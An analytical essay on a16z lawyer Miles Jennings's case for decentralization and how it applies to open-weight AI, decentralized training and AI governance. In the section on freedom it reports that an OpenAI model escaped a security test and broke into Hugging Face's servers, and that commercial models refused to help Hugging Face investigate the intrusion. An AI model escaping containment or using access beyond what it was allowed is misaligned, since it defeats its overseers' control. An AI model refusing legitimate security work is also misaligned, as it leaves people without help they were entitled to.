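# Miles Jennings on decentralized and open AI as a counterweight to a few large firms

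## Who is Miles Jennings, and why does he want networks that nobody controls?

Miles Jennings is a lawyer who works on cryptocurrency law and policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He argues that a few large companies control too much of what people do online, that this harms competition and personal freedom, and that the law should reward people who build networks no company controls. His published case is almost entirely about crypto, and he mentions AI only in passing. But his reasoning is general, and people who worry that a handful of companies will control AI have made similar arguments.

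Jennings started working on crypto in 2017, with the blockchain software company ConsenSys. According to the Federalist Society's speaker profile, *Miles Jennings*, he was a partner at the law firm Latham & Watkins, where he co-chaired a crypto task force of more than 80 lawyers, and he joined a16z's crypto fund, a16z crypto, as general counsel in August 2021. He had already been outside counsel to the fund and the startups it had invested in, according to a16z's hiring announcement, *Miles Jennings* (2021). In March 2025 Chris Dixon, who founded the fund, made him head of policy too, according to CryptoRank's *Leadership transition at a16z Crypto with Miles Jennings named head of policy* (2025).

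His exact title today is less certain. The firm's biography, a16z crypto's *Miles Jennings*, lists him as Head of Policy & General Counsel, and he was still speaking for a16z in May 2026 at a Stanford law conference, in a session listed as Kerr and Jennings (2026), *Decentralized Infrastructure*. In October 2026, however, Chris Dixon (2026), in *a16z Frontier*, renamed the fund and widened it from crypto to startups working on new technologies generally. Dixon said the fund would keep investing in crypto and campaigning on crypto regulation. He named the fund's leaders but did not mention Jennings, so the title in the biography is the last one the firm is known to have given him.

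His argument uses a few technical terms. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep under common rules, with no single owner. A token is a digital unit recorded on a blockchain and used for payment, reward or voting. A crypto network is an online service that runs on a blockchain and pays or governs its participants with tokens, so that strangers supply the computers and work that a company would otherwise buy. Many of these networks have a DAO (decentralized autonomous organization), a group that governs the network, usually by voting, with one vote per token. Dixon pointed out in *Why decentralization matters*, a 2018 a16z crypto essay, that members who dislike the result can leave by selling their tokens or, at the extreme, by "forking" the network, which means copying its software and starting a rival version.

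### What the law is supposed to achieve

Jennings gives the shortest full statement of his position in *Decentralization Is Why We Fight for Crypto*, a column that the crypto news site CoinDesk published on 17 December 2024. He defines decentralization as "the distribution of control and decision-making, eliminating the need for a central authority". He thinks the US crypto industry has won its fight for survival against a hostile administration and should now help write the laws that will govern it for decades. He argues that those laws should give networks a reason to decentralize, and he expects three results if they do.

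Jennings argues that decentralization would make it harder for the largest technology, finance and entertainment companies to take over blockchain services the way they took over earlier networks. He wants the next version of the internet to favour "Little Tech", a16z's name for startups. He also thinks founders would benefit from giving up unilateral control, because they would be creating the same sort of public infrastructure as email and the web, which grew quickly because anyone could build on their shared rules. Finally, he expects decentralization to protect consumers. Minimum standards of decentralization would make tokens behave more like commodities than company shares, which he expects to reduce volatility, scams and "pump-and-dump" schemes, where insiders talk up a price and then sell.

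The consumer claim is the weakest of these. Ending the founders' control of a network keeps them from changing the rules or draining the money, but it does little about speculation. Bitcoin is Jennings's standard example of an asset nobody controls, and its price has fallen by more than half several times.

Jennings thinks decentralization is useful, but that founders need a legal incentive to pursue it because centralization is easier. It is convenient to decide things alone and tempting to keep the profits. In one of two essays that a16z gave to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of stocks and bonds, he compares centralization to gravity and decentralization to a rocket. The SEC published the essays with the record of its *Meeting with Representatives of AH Capital Management, LLC (A16z)* (2025). Jennings acknowledges that a company under one leader moves fast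 and sometimes makes better products (he mentions Steve Jobs and Jony Ive at Apple), while attempts to spread control have historically cost more, produced less and gone slower. A founder who decentralizes has to seek consensus, dilute their own stake and invite in outsiders who make them less important. The easiest course is to put a product on a blockchain and only pretend to decentralize, and he says firms that do this have an edge over honest competitors.

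He doubts that antitrust law alone can fix the problem, because he thinks it often hits the wrong companies or produces rules that only incumbents can afford to follow. He mentions AI once in this essay, listing who controls AI tools among the everyday questions that decentralization bears on, alongside questions about social media and banking.

Jennings says blockchains have changed the economics, so that people now know how to decentralize at scale. As evidence, he cites a total crypto market value above $3 trillion and an estimated 30 to 60 million real monthly users. Those figures show that many people buy and use tokens, but not who controls the networks, and Jennings warns in the same essay that using a blockchain does not make a project decentralized. His better evidence is Ethereum, a large blockchain whose scattered community has made major engineering changes while the network kept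 running. Ethereum is an impressive example, but he discusses few others in any detail.

### The control-based test

A law that rewards decentralization needs a way to determine which networks qualify. Jennings's second essay in the SEC file proposes a control-based test, under which a network is decentralized if no person or group can unilaterally control it.

The reasoning starts from the purpose of securities law, which makes companies disclose information because people who buy shares depend on managers who know more about the business than they do. The law doesn't require this disclosure for a commodity such as wheat, because its buyers don't depend on a manager. Tokens can resemble either shares or commodities. If Amazon issued a token whose value came from its cloud computing business, holders would need the protection of securities law even if Amazon had promised them nothing, because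 Amazon could shut that business down tomorrow. Bitcoin holders don't depend on anyone in this way, since no one is in a position to shut Bitcoin down.

Two invented networks, Alder and Birch, show how the test works. Both rent out spare storage space on people's computers. Alder runs on ten thousand computers in forty countries, but it fails the test because a company holds a key that lets it replace the software on all of them overnight. The company could raise fees, freeze accounts or issue itself new tokens. Birch passes with only five hundred computers, because nobody holds a master key and a change takes effect only as the independent operators choose to install it. Ten developers still write nearly all the improvements, but they can't make anyone use them.

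A definition based on how computers connect could rank the two the other way round. *Decentralisation in the blockchain space*, a glossary article in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, sorts networks this way. A centralized network has one hub, while in a distributed one every computer has roughly the same number of links, so the network survives the loss of a few. Alder could be highly distributed in this sense, but Jennings cares about who can change the rules.

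Jennings also uses Birch to show where he disagrees with the SEC's 2019 framework, the agency's earlier guidance on when securities law covers a token. As he reads it, the framework counted it against a network if somebody controlled it or if holders relied on the continuing work of a small team. Birch's ten developers would therefore have been a legal liability. Their safest option would have been to hide their work or stop it, which leaves token holders with neglected software. Jennings calls this a paradox, because a rule meant to protect holders exposed them to more risk. He would remove continuing work from the definition and address it through light disclosure requirements instead.

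| Network | 2019 framework, as Jennings reads it | Jennings's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Someone controls it (Alder) | Securities law applies | Securities law applies |
| Nobody controls it, but a small team keeps developing it (Birch) | Securities law applies | Light disclosure and fewer limits on selling tokens |
| Nobody controls it and holders rely on no team | Securities law does not apply | Securities law does not apply |

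This is a real improvement for networks like Birch, but harder cases remain. Say Birch starts deciding upgrades by token vote, one investor owns 25% of the tokens, and only 40% of the tokens are ever used to vote. That investor wins every vote while owning far less than a majority. A regulator could handle this with a threshold that accounts for turnout. But suppose three investors hold that 25% between them and privately agree to vote together. Their agreement wouldn't appear in the project's code or ledger, and Jennings wants criteria that anyone can check at any time by reading those two records.

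He lists ten possible criteria, including that a network be open source, open to all without permission, and immutable, meaning nobody can alter it. The immutability criterion is in tension with his praise for Ethereum, which he admires for having changed so much. He leaves the details to "builders and others in the trenches", so builders would help set the criteria their own networks have to meet.

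Jennings's employer, a16z, has a financial stake in the result. He gives the tokens of Solana and Uniswap as examples of the assets he has in mind, and Dixon lists both projects among the fund's investments. Fewer restrictions on selling such tokens would be worth a lot to a16z. Readers can judge the logic of the test without considering this stake, but his descriptions of opponents as "bad actors" deserve some skepticism.

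Congress has not passed the law Jennings wanted. In the newsletter *America Should Out-Open China*, the crypto advocacy group Coin Center defended the CLARITY Act, a crypto market bill, for reasons close to his, saying it protected developers who have no power to seize assets or stop transactions. The bill had failed by the end of September 2026, according to The Block's *Clarity Act’s failure gave crypto 'faster' regulatory wins, Bitwise CIO says* (2026). Matt Hougan, Bitwise's chief investment officer, saw an upside in quick action by the SEC but warned that the rules could change. Rules that could change are a poor substitute from Jennings's point of view, because he blames regulatory uncertainty for much of the industry's fake decentralization.

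### The argument from liberty

Jennings mentions freedom only briefly in the CoinDesk column, but he had argued for it at more length in a16z crypto's *Machiavelli for DAOs*, an earlier pair of essays on how crypto networks should govern themselves. Before those essays, *Principles and Models of Decentralization* (Jennings, 2022) set out his general approach and listed reduced censorship as a benefit, along with fairer ownership and greater diversity. In the Machiavelli essays, he argues that blockchain services enable decentralization, which reduces censorship and promotes liberty. Liberty, he argues, lets people oppose those in power, and that opposition drives progress.

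He argues hardest for the last two steps, using an argument from James Burnham's 1943 book *The Machiavellians*. Burnham held that every large organization ends up under a small group of leaders, because running it takes specialists and most members lack the time to follow what they do. This is called the "iron law of oligarchy". Burnham also held that leaders use their position to stay in power, and that only rivals with power of their own can stop them, since promises and morality will not. Where people are free to criticize, rivals expose the leaders' mistakes and force corrections before the damage becomes fatal.

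Jennings's explanation of why opposition is useful is plausible, but he gives little evidence that opposition produces more progress overall. He points to the Soviet Union and China, where ruling classes formed despite efforts to abolish economic differences. Those cases support the iron law but don't show whether opposition speeds up progress. He doesn't compare contested organizations with uncontested ones, and his own Apple example suggests that a leader who can overrule everybody sometimes does better.

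Jennings bases the link between decentralization and censorship on the example of a social network with many independent apps built on a shared base layer that takes no position on speech. If one app removes hate speech, users who object can move to another without splitting the shared network. This works only if there are several good apps. Jennings recognizes that one app might attract nearly everyone, and suggests cutting payments to any app that handles more than half of the activity. He simply assumes that less censorship means more liberty, though someone whom harassers have driven off a network might disagree.

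The first step in the argument, from blockchains to decentralization, is the weakest, and most of the reasons come from Jennings himself. In the first *Machiavelli for DAOs* essay he writes that most DAOs have failed to cope with the social realities of shared government. Few members vote, tokens are unevenly spread, and some projects engage in "decentralization theater". The iron law applies to DAOs as well, and he names a network's original developers as the people most likely to end up in charge. The theory behind his fear of concentrated power therefore also predicts that power will concentrate in the networks he recommends. He accepts that leaders will emerge and proposes designing voting systems that set them against one another, though he concedes that giving any group such a role could undermine the decentralization it is meant to protect.

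In the same newsletter, Coin Center recommended a more recent essay on a similar subject, "The Machiavellian Case for Decentralized Networks", without naming its author. The title sounds like Jennings, but that is not enough to credit him with it. According to Coin Center's summary, the essay makes the practical argument that any network for settling payments that grows big enough will attract incumbents who want to control it, and that decentralization is the defence. This claim is narrower than Jennings's chain of reasoning from blockchains to progress, and easier to defend because it depends only on powerful companies wanting control of valuable things.

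## Does AI run by a few firms threaten competition and freedom?

Jennings has said very little about AI in public. His closest statement is an item in a16z's December 2023 list of "big ideas" for 2024. The item, in a16z crypto's *A few of the things we’re excited about in crypto (2024)*, warns that when a few people control "a powerful system or platform", they can too easily encroach on users' freedoms. Coinspeaker's *a16z Crypto Reveals Top Trends to Look Forward to in Crypto* credits the item to Jennings. A version in a16z crypto's newsletter *new year, new ideas, new ways* adds that decentralization promotes competition and gives users more choice and ownership. He may have had AI in mind, but the warning isn't specific to it and would apply equally to a bank or a social network.

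The same list has a separate item on AI that presents blockchains as a counterbalance to models that only the technology giants can afford to build. BeInCrypto credits that item to the firm, and nothing connects it to Jennings. In the podcast episodes that a16z lists, he discusses tokens, policy and how to structure a crypto startup, while colleagues such as Eddy Lazzarin do the episodes on AI. Apart from the passing mention in his SEC essay, Jennings is not known to have said anything more on the subject. The arguments about AI below come from his colleagues and allies. They fit his reasoning well, but his agreement with them is an inference.

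### The competition argument

Chris Dixon makes the argument at greatest length. In *AI, Crypto, and Building the Next Internet with a16z's Chris Dixon* (George and Dixon, February 2025), he and George discussed whether a small set of companies or a broad community would control AI. Dixon said he had been shocked by how secretive AI research had become. The labs cited safety, but he thinks secrecy was also very effective at keeping competitors out.

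Chris Dixon expects people to get their answers from three to five large AI systems instead of visiting websites. Search engines have long copied snippets from websites, but they also sent readers to those sites, which could make money from the visits. If a chatbot gives someone the whole recipe, that person has no need to visit the recipe site. Dixon compares the likely result to American television in the 1970s, with its four channels, and asks how a new website would ever find an audience. He also says startups already pay "a giant tax" to the big internet companies to reach customers. He predicts in Conversations with Tyler's *Chris Dixon on Blockchains, AI, and the Future of the Internet* that AI on its current course will reward companies with large amounts of data and capital.

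Others at a16z concentrate on open-weight models, AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. (a16z usually calls them "open source", although the parameters alone don't show how a company trained its model.) Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, argue that these models counter market concentration because a startup can build on one without paying to train it. They cite research estimating that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70% and saved consumers $25 billion. They want the government to buy open tools and give startups and researchers affordable computing. Ben Horowitz, a founder of the firm, took the same side in July 2026. Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini (2026), in *Ben Horowitz*, discuss what would happen if a few frontier labs, the companies that train the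 most capable models, came to dominate AI.

Dixon weakens his own case in the same interview. He says ChatGPT and Claude don't seem to have strong network effects, meaning that they don't become much more useful to each person as more people join, and that users can switch between them fairly easily. He thinks the companies' main risk is a price war. A company in that position probably couldn't overcharge its users for long. But this doesn't help the recipe site, which loses its visitors whichever chatbot people use. Dixon's argument is much stronger for businesses that depend on AI companies to reach an audience than for people who use chatbots.

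### How much competition is there?

There was plenty of competition between models in 2026. In July, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert ranked the leading labs in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. He put Anthropic first, OpenAI second, and Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup that had raised far less money than either, third. Moonshot's model, Kimi K3, was open-weight, and so was the model from China's Zhipu, which came fifth. Google's DeepMind came seventh, despite Google's enormous cash flow. Lambert estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by three to five months, whereas people had previously debated a gap of six to nine months. Rankings like this go out of date within months, but the market is not closed to rivals if a small newcomer can reach third place.

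Customers are also moving away from US labs. The venture capital firm Wing VC reports in *Kimi* that these labs' share of the traffic on OpenRouter fell from about 70% to about 30% in twelve months. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to many models, so its customers are the ones most willing to switch, and its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT directly. For the same reason, Ramaswamy and Perault go too far when they use a study by a16z and OpenRouter to say that Chinese open models reached 30% of "all AI usage" in some weeks of 2025. The choices of large companies are better evidence, because these companies have a lot to lose from a bad choice. The Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb and DoorDash among the American users of Chinese open-weight models, according to The Record in November 2026.

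The savings may be smaller than a16z suggests. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out that an open-weight model still costs money to run, and the bill grows with use. Wing VC puts Kimi K3 at $0.94 per benchmark task, against $0.55 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and $0.31 for Grok 4.5, because K3 generates so much text. A company that switched from either of those models to K3 for that sort of work would have paid more. The 70% estimate also doesn't explain why more customers hadn't already switched in 2025 if they could save that much. Some presumably found the closed models better, and others may have found switching inconvenient.

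Closed labs still charge developers much more than it costs to run their models. Wing VC estimates that they keep more than 80% of the revenue after paying that cost, while companies that host open models keep 40 to 45%. The difference might reflect market power, or labs might need it to recover the cost of training.

The case for concern is stronger for computing. In The Blockchain Socialist's *AI, Empire, and the Left's Missing Voice w/ Nick Srnicek*, a critic of the technology industry argues that AI startups still depend on the infrastructure of the companies they are supposed to disrupt. a16z crypto's *Why AI is so centralized*, an episode with the founders of the decentralized computing startup Gensyn, starts from a similar claim that a few big companies control most of the infrastructure behind AI. Ten good models from ten labs would give a startup real choice, but less than it seems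 if all ten run in the same three companies' data centres.

Rivalry among the labs therefore answers part of the competition argument. It protects people who buy AI, at least while open models stay only a few months behind, but it does little for websites that lose their readers or for labs that rent their computers from a competitor.

### Who would pay for the next model?

Open models might also damage the competition they are supposed to support, if they leave nobody able to afford the next big training run. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made this argument in July 2026, just after Moonshot announced K3. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, he also warned that a world dominated by them could end in "full AI communism". He meant that private investment would disappear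 and the state would provide AI as public infrastructure.

Coin Center replied that nobody called Linux communist, although free software like it destroyed the profits of companies that sold the same thing. Ball answered that frontier AI, unlike ordinary software, needs enormous capital. Coin Center responded that the internet needed enormous capital too, for cables and data centres, while its basic protocols stayed free. Profits moved to services, applications and security, and Coin Center expects AI profits to do the same.

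The internet is a poor comparison for open-weight AI. The companies that laid the cables charged people to use them, and the protocols they gave away had cost little to write. The developer of an open-weight model gives away the expensive part. Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that programmers can donate their time to a free software project, but training a model takes hardware and electricity that somebody has to buy.

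Publishing a model can make it harder for a lab to recover the cost of training it. In a made-up example, a lab spends $1.2 billion training a model, then sells answers at $1 per batch. Each batch costs 40 cents to generate, so the lab earns 60 cents a batch and recovers its money after two billion batches. If it publishes the model, a hosting company with the same running costs and no training costs can charge 50 cents. The lab has to match that price, so it earns 10 cents a batch and needs to sell twelve billion. The lower price would have to increase its sales sixfold, or the lab would need to make up the money elsewhere.

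Some companies that release open models can make money elsewhere. Nvidia is expanding its family of open models in the hope of selling more chips, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions after other companies start hosting its K3 model, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that those hosts extend Moonshot's reach, since it has too few chips to serve everyone itself. Coin Center is probably right that someone will fund open models. But if the money comes from selling chips and computing, control of AI may shift to that layer, which has the least competition.

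Kristian Stout also makes the economic case against Ball in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). Stout argues that if customers value the most advanced models, they will keep paying for them, and free substitutes pose little threat. If customers switch, he argues, the advanced models weren't worth the extra price, and this is ordinary competition. But customers might value the best model a great deal and still pay extra for it only during the four months before an open one catches up, which may be too little time for its developer to recover the cost of training it.

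Lambert agrees with Ball about the effect on investment but thinks he is wrong to regret it. In the Interconnects article, Lambert expects open models to cut the labs' profits and make investors less willing to fund them, which would slow the arrival of the most powerful systems. He considers that good for society because it allows more time to solve hard problems and leaves any one company with less power. He doesn't expect it to ruin OpenAI or Anthropic. His position seems the most reasonable in the dispute. Anyone who worries about a few labs having too much power should see slower growth in those labs' budgets as partly a benefit, although the delay would harm people waiting for a medical discovery.

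### The freedom argument

Whoever runs an AI service can refuse users' requests, read what they type or close their accounts. Competition helps users with these problems only if rival services behave differently.

Competing AI products sometimes fail to give users an alternative because they have similar rules. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a security test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. According to Coin Center, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial frontier models, which refused to process the attacker's commands. It finished the investigation with Zhipu's GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines, so it didn't have to send the stolen credentials outside the company. Nobody set out to censor Hugging Face, and the refusals probably came from rules against helping hackers.

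Ramaswamy and Perault argue for open models on privacy grounds, citing a US government report which found that such models let people use AI without sharing their data with third parties. Stout describes what a provider can otherwise see, including payment details and patterns in a customer's queries. He considers this an advantage because it lets a company catch people who misuse its model. He has a point, but a company can also use this information to identify dissidents.

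Coin Center's worry about losing access is more about governments. It says foreign companies are reluctant to depend on American models after Washington imposed export controls on Anthropic. It also cites a diplomatic cable, published by Reuters, in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly told diplomats to play down fears of an AI "kill switch". Switching from Anthropic to OpenAI wouldn't protect a customer in Brazil from this, since both companies are subject to the same government. Jennings's colleagues Jay Drain Jr. and Scott Duke Kominers make a similar point about identity in a16z crypto's *Special edition*. They argue that as bots fill the internet, people will need a way to prove they are human, and they want users to control that proof instead of a platform.

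Very few people make the decisions inside a lab. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic planned to go public with a trust electing most of its board, while its seven co-founders would hold, through a company, a single share carrying 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Ordinary shareholders couldn't outvote them, and customers would have no vote. Anthropic would clearly fail Jennings's control-based test, but so would nearly every company. He wrote the test for networks, and it doesn't assess whether the people in control are using their power badly.

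Open-weight models do somewhat better on the test, but a model released by one company is still not decentralized. Nobody can take back a copy of K3 that someone has already downloaded. However, Moonshot alone decides whether to publish the next version, and an old copy loses value quickly when models improve every month. Dixon called open models "a little fragile" for this reason.

K3 is also too big for most people to run. Its 2.8 trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fill the memory of 175 laptops with 16 gigabytes apiece. Most users will rent it from a hosting company, which can read their requests and close their accounts just as OpenAI can, though they can move to another host and keep the same model. What the model has learned is also a concern. Coin Center itself expects Chinese models to carry the Communist Party's values, and the Stanford computer scientist James Landay told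 Scientific American that organizations should be cautious about models whose origins they can't fully examine.

Even so, the freedom argument is stronger than the competition argument, because several labs can compete hard on price and still refuse the same requests or obey the same government. A company that runs an open model on its own machines has an alternative, as Hugging Face did.

### Does a16z's money discredit the argument?

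a16z is an odd champion for the little guy. It raised $2.2 billion for its fifth crypto fund in May 2026, according to StationLM's *Crypto Fund 5* (2026). White House officials and senior Republican aides regularly call the firm first when they consider moves that could affect AI companies, as Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reported. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, adds that it helped launch a $100 million political fund and successfully pushed for an executive order against state AI laws. Johnston's article, a survey by the watchdog group The Midas Project, lists 18 of the firm's most notorious investments and argues that a16z wants to write the rules while its companies break them.

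The firm also has a financial stake in the solution it recommends. Dixon's examples of how crypto could open up AI were Gensyn, the media rights registry Story Protocol and the identity project World, and a16z has invested in all three. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded World, so this isn't a simple contest between a16z and the big labs. Investors in new technology have reason to be optimistic in public. When a16z renamed its crypto fund, Tomlin (2026) reviewed the fund's old forecasts in *A16z’s crypto predictions aged like milk* and, as the title suggests, judged that they had aged badly.

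The firm answers that it speaks for startups. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) call bad government policy the number one threat to startups, which fits awkwardly with Dixon's warnings about dominant companies. On tokens, a16z states in a notice beneath the Dixon interview that it acts "in its own financial interest" and has no special power over the projects it invests in. That disclosure is honest, but few people read notices beneath transcripts.

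None of this makes the argument wrong, because whether a few companies control AI computing is a question of fact that doesn't depend on a16z's investments. Nearly everyone in the debate has a stake, including Ball, whose employer sells closed models. Microsoft (2026), itself a large firm, hosts an August letter in favour of open-weight models. Dismissing that letter because Microsoft rents out the computers to run them would be just as lazy.

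A speaker's motive is a good reason to check claims that depend on their word, such as a usage study that a16z helped produce, or the idea that the remedy is a product in a16z's portfolio. It also makes admissions that go against the speaker's interest more believable. In his interview, Dixon conceded that people can easily switch chatbots and that the answer to lost web traffic doesn't have to involve crypto.

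## Could crypto networks build and govern AI at the scale required?

Supporters of crypto networks want strangers to pool their computers, train open-weight models together and vote on what to do with them, so that each new model doesn't depend on a company. Groups of strangers have now trained models of up to 72 billion parameters over the internet, but a frontier lab can use hundreds of times more computing power. Such groups have a worse record at governing than at training models, as Jennings admits.

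### Training a model over the internet

Training a model means running batches of text through it and slightly correcting its parameters after each batch. In a data centre, many chips share this work and combine their corrections several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Home internet connections are far too slow for that. Epoch AI (2025), in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, calculated how long training would take for DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, so each exchange of corrections would take about eight days, and the roughly 235,000 exchanges needed would take about 5,000 years.

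The main solution is to communicate less. With a method called DiLoCo, each participant trains their own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before everyone averages the changes. This can cut traffic by a factor of 500 with little harm to the model, though the harm grows with the number of participants. Going from one participant to eight lowers quality about as much as cutting the computing by a third. Participants can also round off the numbers they send, or send only the biggest changes and save the rest for later.

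In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined these methods in what seems to be the largest completed run of this kind. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes compressed more than 146-fold. The slow connections therefore wasted only about 5% of the chips' time. Anyone could join without permission, but they needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. On average, 17 participants contributed to each update.

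Pluralis Research, a startup, designed a training system that smaller machines could join. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company split a model into seven consecutive stages, most of them small enough for a single consumer graphics card, and passed compressed data between stages. Outsiders contributed 330 machines over 40 days, about 60 at a time. The system got 63% as much training out of each unit of computing power as a data centre would. Larger models should suit this design better, because doubling a model's width doubles the data passing between stages but quadruples the computing inside them.

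Some later training is easier to spread across scattered machines. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and learns from its scores, and those machines can generate the attempts using a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect, another startup, used more than 800 machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model this way, according to Epoch AI. It then ran its next, larger project, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

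### How far behind are these models?

A common rule of thumb estimates the computation needed to train a model as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where tokens are fragments of text, not crypto tokens. The table gives this estimate for four models trained over the internet, along with their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets about 25%. Lidin and colleagues measured the scores.

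| Model | Parameters | Text tokens | Operations | Who could join | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants | 32.7% |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with the hardware | 67.1% |
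| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | Anyone with the hardware, if there was room | – |

The formula is only approximate. Pluralis measured 3.1 × 10²² operations in its own run, about a fifth more than the estimate.

Covenant-72B, a 2026 model, is about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It did slightly better on MMLU (67.1% against 65.6%) and worse on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning (80.6% against 84.3%). The result is respectable because Meta used nearly twice as much training text, but Llama 2 was already three years old.

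At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing than xAI's Grok 4. That puts Grok 4 at around 6 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 1,000 times as many as Covenant-72B used. The gap may be smaller for other labs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A model at that ceiling would still have used about 200 times as much computing as Covenant-72B.

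Epoch AI found that training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with five-fold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that these projects can gather enough computers this decade. The results from 2026 support that doubt, though one year isn't much evidence when there are so few runs. Twenty-fold growth from Consilience would have produced a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ operations by the end of the year, and Covenant-72B reached less than a tenth of that.

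Donated chips have supported a larger training run than any crypto network has. In September 2026 the nonprofit project Marin began training a model on chips donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters to process each token of text, and the plan was to train it on 18 trillion tokens. That would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many as were used to train Covenant-72B. Marin publishes its code, experiments and training logs, so outsiders can learn from the work without a crypto token, but the project depends on a donor that may not give again.

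Volunteers probably can't close the gap either. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, peaked at less than three times the speed of the network behind Covenant-72B. Bitcoin, which pays the people who run its machines, has attracted about $30 billion of equipment. Epoch AI calculates that that much money could buy a data centre big enough for a frontier training run. Bitcoin's specialized chips can't train AI, but the comparison suggests payment is the most important thing a crypto network could add.

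Large companies can use many of the same techniques. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates this kind of training from community projects. That distinction is essential for Jennings's purposes, because a company that owns all twelve sites still has all the control.

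### What is the blockchain for?

Pooling computers doesn't require a blockchain. Pluralis used a company-run service to admit machines and ordinary databases to track them, and it could remove a machine by declining to renew its credentials. Its own machines also handled the first and last stages and did all the averaging. Avraham and colleagues call the run "permissionless" but acknowledge that it "was not decentralized", and it would fail Jennings's control-based test.

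They also suggest that contributors could charge people to use the model, since nobody can copy all of it if each participant holds only one stage. The revenue might help pay for the next model, but a model sold this way would no longer be open-weight. The protection didn't apply to Pluralis in this run, because it had machines in every stage and so held the whole model.

Checking strangers' work is harder than pooling their machines, because a participant could copy someone else's work or submit junk. The Covenant run tested a sample of the submissions in each round. Suppose a participant's update reduces the model's error by 0.02 on the text they were supposed to train on and by 0.01 on other text. The update looks honest. If the figures are reversed, the participant probably trained on something else and gets a negative score. An ordinary program can do all of this. Participants were coordinated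 through a blockchain called Bittensor, but they stored their updates with Cloudflare, a conventional company. A public ledger could make it harder to tamper with the scores, but whoever runs the checks still decides whose work counts.

Payment is the best reason to use a blockchain. A company can pay contributors by bank transfer, but a network with no company behind it has nobody to sign their contracts. It can instead pay them in new tokens, even before it has customers. A network open to everyone must also make joining expensive, or an attacker could flood it with fake participants. It must then reimburse the honest participants, which is why the engineer David Rosenthal concludes in *Decentralized Systems Aren't* (dshr, 2024) that such a network needs its own currency. The people who buy the tokens carry the risk. If the price collapses, contributors may withdraw their computers partway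 through a training run.

Running a finished model suits these networks better than training one, since one host can answer a question without waiting for the others. Liberman and Liberman (2026), in *We watched social media concentrate*, argue that a decentralized network only has to make the big cloud companies "optional", not beat them. They founded Gonka, a network of this kind, so they have an interest in the claim. The goal is sensible, but the companies that already host open-weight models provide some of the same competition without a blockchain.

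Jennings's firm also wants to use blockchains to identify people. a16z crypto's *AI needs crypto* makes the case for systems like World, which scans a person's iris and gives them a digital ID. People can easily get one ID but would find it very hard to get a second, which makes it difficult for a fraudster to pose as a thousand people. This limit comes mostly from the scan, and a passport office could also limit people to one ID each. The article's argument for a blockchain is that a central issuer could revoke someone's ID, charge for it or help to spy on them, which would matter a great deal to a dissident. But somebody still has to decide which scans count, and a blockchain can't stop people from renting their IDs to bots.

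The article also proposes portable "passports" for AI agents, and tiny payments between them that it argues traditional finance cannot handle. *Agency by design*, another article from a16z crypto, gives reasons to doubt that agents need a blockchain for most of this. Visa and Mastercard already issue credentials for agents with spending limits and audit trails. Researchers at MIT have extended OAuth, a widely used login standard, to record what a person has authorized an agent to do. A blockchain may be more useful when an agent wants to pay a stranger a fraction of a cent, since card fees would exceed the payment. An agent that regularly pays the same party could use a prepaid account instead.

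Blockchain payments are also hard to reverse. In March 2025, attackers broke into the control panel of a trading bot called AiXBT and had it send them 55 ether, Ethereum's currency.

### Who would make the decisions?

A blockchain can count votes among people who don't trust each other and automatically release money when a proposal passes. Jennings sees problems with this kind of governance beyond low turnout and uneven ownership. In the first *Machiavelli for DAOs* essay, published by a16z crypto, he warns that people can buy votes, that private deals can create conflicts of interest, and that nobody holds token holders accountable for bad decisions. He doubts that paying people to vote would help much, because it wouldn't make them better informed.

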